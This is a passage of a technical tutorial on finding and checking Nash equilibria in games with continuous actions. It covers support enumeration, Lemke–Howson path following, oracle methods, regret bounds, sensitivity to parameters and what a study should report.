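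We can bound the number of actions player 2 uses by counting zeros. At an equilibrium, let g(y) be the amount player 2 would lose by playing y for certain. Then g is never negative, and it is zero at every action player 2 uses. If g had more than n zeros, its n-th derivative would be zero somewhere by Rolle's theorem, which the assumption rules out. So player 2 uses at most n actions.

Suppose first that u2 is a polynomial in y. Player 2's distribution then affects player 2's payoff only through the averages of y, y² and so on up to the highest power. These averages form a closed, bounded, convex set of finite dimension, so by the theorem of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, player 1 can again keep only finitely many actions. If u2 is not a polynomial in y, Parthasarathy and Raghavan use a construction by Glicksberg to replace it with one that gives player 2 the same optimal actions.

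Some continuous games have no equilibrium of this kind. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, use one by Glicksberg and Gross as a test. It is zero-sum, with

u1(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 - xy)/(1 + xy)²

on [0, 1]. In its only equilibrium, both players draw from the whole interval and choose a number of at most t with probability (4/π)·arctan √t. A finite mix can come close to this equilibrium but never reach it.

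### When neither payoff is concave

If neither payoff is concave, both players may have to randomize. Sometimes the ties still give the answer. Keep player 1's payoff from the jump game, and let

u2(x, y) = -(y - 0.2)²(y - 0.8)² + 0.05y(x² - 0.24).

Player 1 is indifferent between 0.2 and 0.8 when the average of y is 0.5, so player 2 plays each with probability 1/2. Player 2 is indifferent between the same two values when the average of x² is 0.24, so player 1 plays 0.8 with probability 1/3 and 0.2 with probability 2/3.

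This worked because player 1's payoff depends on player 2's mix only through the average of y, so the best-response curve also gives the best responses to mixes. In general, the curve doesn't give these responses. Suppose three of player 1's actions earn 3, 0 and 2 against one action of player 2, and 0, 3 and 2 against another. The third action is best against an even mix of the two, although it isn't best against either one alone. An equilibrium may use such an action even if the action never appears on the curve.

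The direct remedy is to restrict both players to a grid of actions, compute the payoffs at every pair of grid points, and solve the resulting finite game. The existence proof for continuous payoffs bounds the regret this can cause. If each player's payoff is convex in their own action, the grid {0, 1} is enough, because one of the endpoints is always a best response, even to a mixed strategy.

A payoff table for two players is a bimatrix game. In an equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to the other player's strategy. The methods below search for probabilities with this property.

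### Trying every support

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses. Support enumeration guesses both supports and checks each guess:

1. Choose player 1's probabilities so that every action in player 2's support earns the same.
2. Choose player 2's probabilities so that every action in player 1's support earns the same.
3. Reject the guess if a probability is negative or if some action outside a support earns more.

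The first two steps only require solving linear equations. As an example, we restrict x in the jump game to 0.2 and 0.8, and y to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's, both multiplied by 1,000.

| | y = 0.2 | y = 0.4 | y = 0.6 | y = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 3, -10 | 1, -10 | -1, -90 | -3, -250 |
| x = 0.8 | 12, -490 | 4, -250 | -4, -90 | -12, -10 |

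There is no pure equilibrium. If each player mixes between two actions, player 2 has six possible supports, and player 1 is indifferent between their own two actions only if the average of y is 0.5.

| Player 2's support | Probability of the smaller y | Probability of x = 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4 | impossible | – | average of y is below 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | y = 0.4 earns more |
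| 0.2, 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | y = 0.4 and 0.6 earn more |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | equilibrium |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | y = 0.6 earns more |
| 0.6, 0.8 | impossible | – | average of y is above 0.5 |

The grid doesn't include 0.5, so player 2 splits the probability of that action between the two neighbouring grid points. In the original game, player 1's regret is still zero and player 2's is 0.1² = 0.01. If the grid includes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the exact equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the grid game, because restricting the actions only removes possible deviations.

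With six actions each, there are 63 × 63 = 3,969 pairs of supports to guess from, and with 101 actions each there are about 6 × 10⁶⁰, so it makes sense to try small supports first. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) cites a proof that two-player games with random payoffs usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. Grids of smooth payoffs aren't random, but their equilibria often have small supports too.

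### Following a path

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a method in 1964 that avoids guessing. It starts from an artificial point at which every action of both players has zero probability. It then relaxes the equilibrium condition for one chosen action and follows the path along which all the other actions still satisfy it.

Take the table above with only y = 0.4 and y = 0.6, and relax the condition for x = 0.8:

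1. Player 1 plays 0.8, to which player 2's best response is 0.6.
2. Player 2 plays 0.6, to which player 1's best response is 0.2.
3. Player 1 moves probability from 0.8 to 0.2 until 0.4 becomes as good as 0.6 for player 2. This happens when 0.8 has probability 1/3.
4. Player 2 moves probability from 0.6 to 0.4 until 0.8 becomes as good as 0.2 for player 1. This happens at 1/2.

Now x = 0.8 is a best response again, so every action satisfies the condition and the path ends at the equilibrium.

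The first two steps look like repeated best responses, but in the third, player 1 stops as soon as player 2 is indifferent instead of moving all the way to 0.2. If the game has no exact ties of certain kinds, only one step is possible at each point and the path can't return to an earlier point, so it must end at an equilibrium. The path is usually short, but in some games its length grows exponentially with the number of actions.

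Votroubek compared two solvers on two-player games with random payoffs, running each 100 times per game size with a 20-second limit. A path-following program from the Gambit library always finished, averaging 0.18 seconds with 20 actions per player. Gurobi, given the equilibrium conditions as equations and inequalities, averaged 0.81 seconds at that size and finished only 59 per cent of the games with 40 actions. On zero-sum games with 20 actions, linear programming took 0.02 milliseconds. Checking whether a game is strategically zero-sum before using a general solver can therefore save time.

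### Adding best responses one at a time

Most points on a fine grid are useless, because no player would choose them. Oracle methods start with a few actions and add only those that are best responses:

1. Give each player a small set of actions.
2. Find an equilibrium of the finite game on these sets.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix over the whole action interval, and compute both regrets.
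4. Stop if both regrets are at most ε. Otherwise add the best responses to the sets and return to step 2.

The "oracle" is whatever routine finds the best response in step 3. Even against a mixed strategy, the routine maximizes over only one number, so the methods for drawing best-response curves still apply.

To keep the arithmetic short, we start the jump game with actions 0.2 and 0.8 for player 1 and player 2's responses to them, 0.3 and 0.9. In every round, player 2 mixes two actions with a weighted average of 0.5, so player 1 has no regret and needs no new action.

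| Round | Player 2 mixes | Probability of x = 0.8 | Action added for player 2 | Player 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.525 | 0.3125 | 0.4875 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.4875, 0.525 | 0.34375 | – | 0.0004 |

The regret falls by three quarters each round, and the probability of playing 0.8 approaches 1/3. With ε = 0.001, the method stops in round 5, when player 2 has six actions. An even grid with the same spacing around 0.5 would need about 28 actions.

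Player 2 still mixes two neighbouring actions at the end, although the exact equilibrium uses only one. In this game their average is 0.5, which is player 2's equilibrium action, so merging them gives the exact answer for player 2. In other games we can try merging neighbouring actions and then recompute the regrets.

### Why the method stops

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the approach in 2003 for finite zero-sum games. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* credits *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) with extending it to continuous payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. Kroupa and Votroubek then removed the zero-sum assumption and proved that for any continuous payoffs and any ε > 0, the method stops after finitely many rounds at an ε-equilibrium.

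If the payoffs have a Lipschitz bound L, a short proof shows that the method stops. At the equilibrium in step 2, a player can't gain by switching to any action already in their set, so a new best response within ε/L of one of those actions can gain at most ε. Whenever a player's regret exceeds ε, that player's new action must therefore be more than ε/L away from all the old ones. An interval of length 1 has room for only about L/ε such actions. In the jump game, L is 0.345 for player 1 and 2.52 for player 2, so with ε = 0.001 the method stops within about 2,900 rounds from any start, though the run above took five.

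With ε = 0, the method may never stop. In that case, the mixes it produces have at least one convergent subsequence, and the limit of every such subsequence is an exact equilibrium, but the full sequence might not converge.

The guarantee requires global best responses. If a local solver returns a lower peak, the method underestimates the regret and may stop too early. If the payoff of the oracle's response is up to η below the true maximum, the final regret can be as high as ε + η.

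An oracle method also finds only one equilibrium. In the three-equilibrium game, a search that starts from x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 ends at once because this pair is already an equilibrium.

### Tests on non-zero-sum games

One of Kroupa and Votroubek's examples has both players choosing from [-1, 1], with payoffs

u1 = -3x²y² - 2x³ + 3y³ + 2xy - x,

u2 = 2x²y² + x²y - 4y³ - x² + 4y.

Their program finds an equilibrium in which player 1 plays x = -1 with probability 55.8 per cent and x ≈ 0.11 otherwise, while player 2 plays y ≈ 0.72. We can check this with the procedure for jumps. Player 2's payoff isn't concave on the whole interval, but player 2 still has only one best response to any mix, because the expected payoff is convex in y up to some point and strictly concave after it, and y = -1 earns 0 while y = 0.6 always earns at least 1.5. So player 2 plays one action. Player 1's best responses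 tie at y ≈ 0.7166, between x = -1 and x ≈ 0.115. Setting the average slope of player 2's payoff to zero there gives x = -1 a probability of about 55.3 per cent, close to the program's answer.

In 2026 Votroubek ran a newer version on the same game with ε = 0.001. It stopped after eight rounds, which took 0.13 seconds. Player 1 used three actions, including 0.111 and 0.115, and player 2 mixed 0.71 and 0.73, with a weighted average of about 0.716. As in the jump game, the extra actions come from stopping early.

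Votroubek used the same settings for a large collection of games, with Gurobi as the oracle and Gambit to solve the finite games. Most of the games where each player chooses one number took less than 0.2 seconds. Some answers were much more complicated than necessary. In one game, one player mixed 11 actions and the other 12, although equilibria with far fewer actions are known. Reducing ε didn't reliably simplify such answers.

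In the 2021 paper, Kroupa and Votroubek also solved random non-zero-sum games with fourth-degree payoffs on [0, 1], 100 for each number of players. The solution time didn't depend strongly on the number of players, which they attribute to small supports. The paper's averages of 17.69 rounds on finite network games and 5.06 on polynomial ones come from games in which all the payoffs add up to zero.

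The slowest example in Votroubek's thesis has payoffs

u1 = -√|x - y|, u2 = -√|x - tan y|

on [0, 1]. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0), but starting from (1, 1) the method takes 14,424 rounds to reach ε = 0.001. Each finite game has a pure equilibrium, so the method simply repeats best responses. The composite map is h(x) = arctan x, whose slope at 0 is 1, and repeated best responses converge very slowly at that slope. The square roots make this worse, because they turn a small error in an action into a much larger regret.

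### Other solvers from 2025 and 2026

Černý and colleagues improve the finite-game step. They multiply each action's probability by how far its payoff falls short of the best response's, and minimize the largest of these products, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. A local solver first finds a good approximate solution, and branch and bound then searches for an exact one. Their method solved all 96 non-zero-sum test games with several players. Two earlier methods that also guarantee an answer exceeded the limit of one hour per game on 77 and 76 of them. Černý and colleagues suggest using the new solver inside oracle methods.

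Another approach adjusts the strategies gradually to reduce the sum of the players' regrets. Martin and Sandholm do this without computing exact best responses. In one version, a neural network learns to predict the best responses, and in the other, each player keeps ten candidate responses that improve during the run. To represent a mixed strategy on an interval, they use another network that turns random noise into actions.

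They ran 64 trials per experiment. Their methods converged fastest on the game by Glicksberg and Gross, which is zero-sum. The non-zero-sum tests included a game with three actions per player and a three-player version of matching pennies. Their methods converged on both, while the others diverged. These two games are finite, so we learn less from the experiments about non-zero-sum games on intervals.

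*DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each mixed strategy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Its main tests are zero-sum games in which each player chooses several numbers at once. Over five runs per setting, the sum of the two players' regrets was on average 35.6 per cent lower than the strongest competitor's in a forest-patrol game, and 24.7 per cent lower in a game about dividing a budget between battlefields. But in one version of the battlefield game, an earlier diffusion method did slightly better, with a summed regret of 0.919 against DiffNash's 0.942. Wang and colleagues estimated best responses with a random search, so the true regrets may be higher.

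Wang and colleagues note that the learning rule behind their method is not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in non-zero-sum games. For two players who each choose one number, an oracle method is simpler and has this guarantee.

### How hard the finite problem is

Finding an equilibrium of a finite two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that must have a solution, for a reason much like the one behind Lemke and Howson's method. Each problem can be described as an enormous network of separate paths and loops, with a quick rule for finding the next and previous points from any point. We are given one end of a path and have to find another end. One must exist because every path in the network has two ends, but following the path step by step may take exponentially long.

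"Complete" means that every problem in PPAD can be translated efficiently into finding an equilibrium. A method that always found equilibria in polynomial time would therefore solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. This is evidence that no such method exists, but not a proof. Černý and colleagues point out that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. That result applies when the allowed regret shrinks as the number of actions grows.

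For a fixed ε, the problem is easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that a game with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses on the order of (log n)/ε² actions. Searching through supports of this size takes more than polynomial time, but much less than exponential time.

For games on intervals, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many actions the finite game needs. With a Lipschitz bound alone, each further decimal place of guaranteed accuracy requires about ten times as many grid points per player, which makes the payoff table about a hundred times larger. The largest finite game in the oracle run above had two actions for player 1 and six for player 2.

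## Checking and reporting the result

A candidate equilibrium can come from a drawing, a formula, a solver or a published paper. The same regret test applies to all of them, because regret depends only on the payoffs and the two strategies.

### Measuring regret

We can check a candidate equilibrium by fixing one player's strategy, maximizing the other's payoff over the whole action interval, and recording the regret. We then do the same with the roles reversed.

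One profitable deviation shows that a candidate is not an exact equilibrium, and checking this takes only two numbers, the player's payoffs with and without the deviation. Confirming an equilibrium is harder because it requires showing that each player's strategy maximizes their payoff over their whole interval, given the other player's strategy.

It's best to test the rounded numbers as printed. In the three-equilibrium game, rounding the smallest equilibrium to (0.058, 0.146) leaves regrets of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which hardly matter.

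Authors combine the two players' regrets in different ways. Martin and Sandholm define exploitability as the sum of the regrets, while *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the same word for the largest regret. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (2023) equates an ε-equilibrium of n players with a regret sum of nε. But one player's regret may make up the whole sum, so a sum of S guarantees only an S-equilibrium. Reporting each player's regret separately avoids this ambiguity.

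Regret should also be judged relative to the scale of the payoffs. *Computing Nash Equilibria* points out that multiplying all payoffs by c multiplies ε by c but leaves the exact equilibria unchanged. Votroubek found the common threshold of 0.001 too strict for two of his test games, so he divided the payoffs by 100 in one and by 1,000 in the other. In the original units, the threshold therefore equals 0.1 and 1, respectively. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), a study of pricing over several periods, also reports regret divided by the best-response payoff. That ratio changes if we add a constant to the payoffs, and it is undefined if the best-response payoff is zero, as it is for player 1 in the jump game when y = 0.5. Dividing regret by the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs against the same opponent strategy avoids both problems.

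### An upper bound from a grid

A grid can miss the best deviation, so the highest payoff on it gives only a lower bound on regret. For an upper bound, we add the most by which the true maximum can exceed the grid maximum. If |u1_xx| ≤ M and the grid has spacing d and includes both endpoints, this is M·d²/8, as shown earlier. Let G be player 1's highest payoff on the grid and U the payoff from the candidate. Then

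G - U ≤ r1 ≤ G - U + M·d²/8.

The bound also holds when player 2 randomizes, because the second derivative of an average payoff is the average of the second derivatives.

The point (0.215, 0.306) is one of the false equilibria of the jump game, where M = 2.64. With a spacing of 0.1, player 1's regret there is between 0.0057 and 0.0091. A spacing of 0.01 narrows that range to between 0.00581 and 0.00585.

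This bound can fail when the payoffs jump. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) discusses this problem for auctions, where a tiny change in a bid can decide who gets the item. Rounding in the right direction sometimes solves this problem. In the earlier pricing game with limited capacity, we can round any deviation down to the nearest grid price. The firm then sells at least as much as it would at the original price, whatever its rival charges, and loses at most d per unit sold. Since its capacity is 2/3 of a unit, the grid maximum is within 2d/3 of the highest payoff the firm can approach.

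Without such an argument, refining the grid may not help. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) shows that its estimate becomes an upper bound on regret when strategies and payoffs are regular enough and the grid is fine enough. It also gives an example in which a player's payoff peaks at exactly √2, and explains that for any grid one can construct a case where the estimate stays wrong.

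### Small regret far from any equilibrium

Even an exact regret close to zero doesn't show that an equilibrium is nearby. Let

u1(x, y) = xy - x²/2 + 0.01x,

u2(x, y) = xy - y²/2.

The derivative of u1 in x is y + 0.01 - x, so b1(y) = min{y + 0.01, 1}, and b2(x) = x. The composite map is

h(x) = min{x + 0.01, 1}.

The composition of the two best-response functions maps every x below 1 to a larger value, so its only fixed point is x = 1 and the only pure equilibrium is (1, 1). Each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own action, so there are no mixed equilibria either.

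Now consider (0.5, 0.5). Player 2 has no regret there. Completing the square in player 1's payoff gives

u1(x, y) = (y + 0.01)²/2 - (x - y - 0.01)²/2,

so player 1's regret is 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. That is about 0.04 per cent of the gap between player 1's best and worst payoffs against y = 0.5, yet both actions are 0.5 away from the equilibrium.

If the last term of u1 is -0.01x instead, player 1's best response is max{y - 0.01, 0} and h(x) = max{x - 0.01, 0}. Since h(x) < x for every x above 0, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The regrets at (0.5, 0.5) are the same as before. An analyst who knows player 1's payoffs only to within 0.01 can't tell which corner is the equilibrium, or whether the game is the earlier one with a line of equilibria.

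The payoffs can also be far from their equilibrium values. In the first version, the players get 0.13 and 0.125 at (0.5, 0.5), but 0.51 and 0.5 at (1, 1). In the second, both get 0 at the equilibrium. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that payoffs at an approximate equilibrium can be very different from those at an exact one, and illustrates this with a small payoff table.

No general regret threshold solves this problem. If we replace 0.01 with a smaller positive number c, the regret falls to c²/2, but the equilibrium stays in the corner.

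Solving the game on a grid can add false equilibria. Suppose both players in the first version can choose only multiples of 0.05. Player 1 would like to play y + 0.01, but the nearest grid point is y. All 21 pairs (x, x) on the grid are therefore exact equilibria of the grid game. The false ones disappear once the spacing is below 0.02. It therefore helps to compare both the strategies and the regrets from several grids. In the experiments in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), both converged as the grid became finer.

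*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes strong approximations, which lie near a fixed point, from weak ones, which the map barely moves. Here x = 0.5 is a weak approximation, since h moves it by only 0.01. *Nash without Numbers* proposes measuring the distance from each player's strategy to that player's best responses, which doesn't require numerical payoffs. But a small distance, like a weak approximation, doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is nearby, and at (0.5, 0.5) the distance is also only 0.01.

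A run of Votroubek's slowest example, whose only equilibrium is (0, 0), shows the problem. Regret in this example is the square root of a distance, so the final regret of 0.001 means that the actions x and arctan x differ by 0.000001. For small x this difference is about x³/3, so the run stops at x ≈ 0.014. Reducing the regret to 0.0001 would only bring x down to about 0.003 and would take roughly 310,000 rounds instead of 14,424.

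### When small regret does imply closeness

In both examples, the slope of h is equal to or very close to 1 around the candidate. If the slope stays well away from 1, a small error does imply that an equilibrium is nearby.

Suppose that h is continuous and the slope of F(x) = h(x) - x is at most -s near a trial action x, for some s > 0. If F(x) is positive, F must reach zero within a distance of F(x)/s to the right. If F(x) is negative, it must do so within |F(x)|/s to the left. Either way, there is an equilibrium action x* with

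|x - x*| ≤ |h(x) - x|/s.

If the slope of F is at least s instead, the same bound holds with left and right exchanged. We then also have to check that moving that distance keeps us inside the interval. The slope condition has to hold over the whole distance, where it also rules out a second equilibrium. Setting s = 1 - q gives the earlier bound for contractions.

To use this with regrets, we need to convert payoffs into actions. Suppose u1_xx ≤ -m1 everywhere. At player 1's best response b1(y), a small move into the interval can't raise the payoff, so Taylor's theorem gives

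r1 ≥ m1·(x - b1(y))²/2.

Player 1's action is therefore within √(2·r1/m1) of the best response, and the same holds for player 2 with r2 and m2. If the slope of b1 is at most L1 in absolute value, then

|h(x) - x| ≤ |x - b1(y)| + |b1(y) - b1(b2(x))| ≤ √(2·r1/m1) + L1·√(2·r2/m2).

Dividing the right side by s bounds the distance to x*.

For the rough candidate (0.06, 0.15) in the three-equilibrium game, m1 = m2 = 2, L1 = 1.5, and the two square roots are 0.00075 and 0.002. They combine to 0.00075 + 1.5 × 0.002 = 0.00375. Since the slope of F is at most -0.29 for x between 0 and 0.1, there is an equilibrium within 0.00375/0.29 ≈ 0.013 of x = 0.06. Computing h(0.06) ≈ 0.0592 directly tightens this bound to 0.0027. The true distance is 0.0019.

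Because of the square roots, each further decimal place of accuracy in the action requires about a hundredfold reduction in regret. The bound also weakens as the slope of h approaches 1. With a slope of 0.6 near the equilibrium, the distance is at most about 2.5 times |h(x) - x|, but with a slope of 0.99 it can be about 100 times |h(x) - x|.

Votroubek measures how far apart two mixed strategies are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the jump game, the oracle run in the previous section ended with regrets of at most 0.0004. Player 1's mix was then about 0.006 from the exact equilibrium strategy, and player 2's was about 0.017 away. Votroubek also tracks the distance between strategies in successive rounds, but a small value shows only that the strategies have nearly stopped changing. In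 his slow example, each of the last rounds moves an action by only about 0.000001.

### How equilibria move with a parameter

Payoffs often contain numbers that someone estimated, so it's worth checking how the equilibria change when those numbers do. Write h(x, c) for a composite map that depends on a parameter c, and let m be its slope in x at an equilibrium x*. Differentiating x* = h(x*, c) with respect to c gives

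dx*/dc = h_c/(1 - m),

where h_c is the derivative of h in c. If m isn't 1, a small change in c moves the equilibrium smoothly. The closer m is to 1, the faster the equilibrium moves.

In the earlier variant of the three-equilibrium game, player 2's best response is c + 0.8x. At c = 0.1, the outer equilibria have h_c = 0.75 and m = 0.6, so x* rises with c at a rate of 1.875. The middle equilibrium has h_c = 1.5 and m = 1.2, so x* falls at a rate of 7.5.

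| c | Smallest x | Middle x | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.021 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.500 | 0.942 |
| 0.12 | 0.119 | 0.336 | 0.970 |
| 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.230 | 0.976 |
| 0.13 | – | – | 0.979 |

Near the merging point found earlier, c₀ ≈ 0.1272, F is approximately a parabola in x that moves up as c rises, so the distance between its two zeros is proportional to √(c₀ - c). The gap shrinks from 0.217 to 0.037 as c rises from 0.12 to 0.127, then closes as c rises by another 0.0002. The middle and largest equilibria meet in the same way at c ≈ 0.0728.

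### Sweeping without switching equilibria

Suppose an analyst wants to plot "the" equilibrium against c and finds it by repeated best responses. The plot depends on where each run starts:

- If c rises and each run starts from the previous answer, the plot follows the smallest equilibrium and jumps from 0.211 to 0.976 at c ≈ 0.127.
- If c falls, the plot follows the largest equilibrium and jumps from 0.789 to 0.024 at c ≈ 0.073.
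- If every run starts just above x = 0.5, the plot jumps from near the smallest equilibrium to near the largest at c ≈ 0.1, although no equilibrium appears or disappears there.

All three plots contain only true equilibria with negligible regret, so checking regret wouldn't reveal the switch. A safer procedure is:

1. At each value of c, scan F for every equilibrium and record its slope m.
2. Use dx*/dc to predict where each equilibrium will be at the next value of c, and match the predictions to the new list.
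3. If the match is unclear or the number of equilibria changes, halve the step in c.

Near a point where two equilibria meet, it is easier to choose the action and solve for the parameter. In this game, substituting player 1's best response into y = c + 0.8x gives

c = y - 0.8(3y² - 2y³).

Plotting c for every y from 0 to 1 shows all the equilibria, including the two turning points at y ≈ 0.296 and y ≈ 0.704. In other games the curve of equilibria can have separate pieces, so the scan is still needed because following one piece can miss equilibria on the others.

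When Judd and colleagues lowered the number of shared customers in their pricing game from 2,700 to 500, two pairs of solutions merged and became complex near 1,188.6, and the program stopped following all four. To compare only two values of the parameter, they took a path through complex numbers, which avoids such mergers. The solutions along that path have no economic meaning, so they can't be used to plot the equilibria in between.

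A parameter sweep has to repeat the global maximization at every step, because a jump in a player's best response can remove an equilibrium even though the solution to the first-order conditions continues smoothly.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the check and to know what the search could have missed:

- The payoffs, the action intervals and the scale of the payoffs.
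- Every equilibrium found, with the region searched.
- The reason there are no others, such as a slope bound or a uniqueness theorem, or a statement that the search was incomplete.
- Each player's regret at the printed strategies, with an upper bound on the error from any grid.
- Both players' payoffs at each equilibrium.
- If the study reports only one equilibrium, the rule for choosing it, such as the smallest one or the limit of best responses from a stated start.

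A short report on the three-equilibrium game would list the three pure equilibria to three decimal places, with regrets below 0.0000002 at the rounded values and payoffs of zero at the exact values. The earlier scan of F rules out any other pure equilibrium, and strict concavity rules out mixed ones.

Published studies usually give part of this information. For most of his test games, Votroubek lists one approximate equilibrium, the running time and the number of rounds, using the same regret threshold of 0.001. The list doesn't include payoffs or the regrets actually reached. The program starts from whatever point the solver finds, so no stated rule determines which equilibrium it returns.

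For the game on [-1, 1] from the previous section, the printed actions and probabilities give regrets of about 0.00101 and 0.0007. The first is slightly above the threshold, probably because of rounding.

Martin and Sandholm (2026), in *Incremental Multiple Oracle*, describe a method that keeps a fixed number of actions per player and gradually improves them. Their three-page abstract covers seven games, including several on the unit interval. They report the results as plots of summed regret, averaged over 16 trials. They estimate regret by maximizing over a fine grid, but don't give the grid's spacing or a bound on the error. The plots also don't show whether different trials reached different equilibria.

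An error bound would have been easy to add for some of the games. In the security game, one player's payoff is e^(-20(x - y)²) and the other's is its negative. The second derivative of either payoff in either action never exceeds 40 in absolute value, so a grid spacing of 0.001 would limit the error to 0.000005 per player.

Judd and colleagues report much more, including the candidates they rejected and the number of equilibria at each market size. For 2,700 shared customers, they print the prices at the two equilibria but not the profits, which we can compute from their demand functions. The firm that serves the mass market earns about 724 and the other about 609. Each firm therefore prefers the equilibrium in which it serves the mass market, and anyone who reported only one equilibrium would need to explain the choice.
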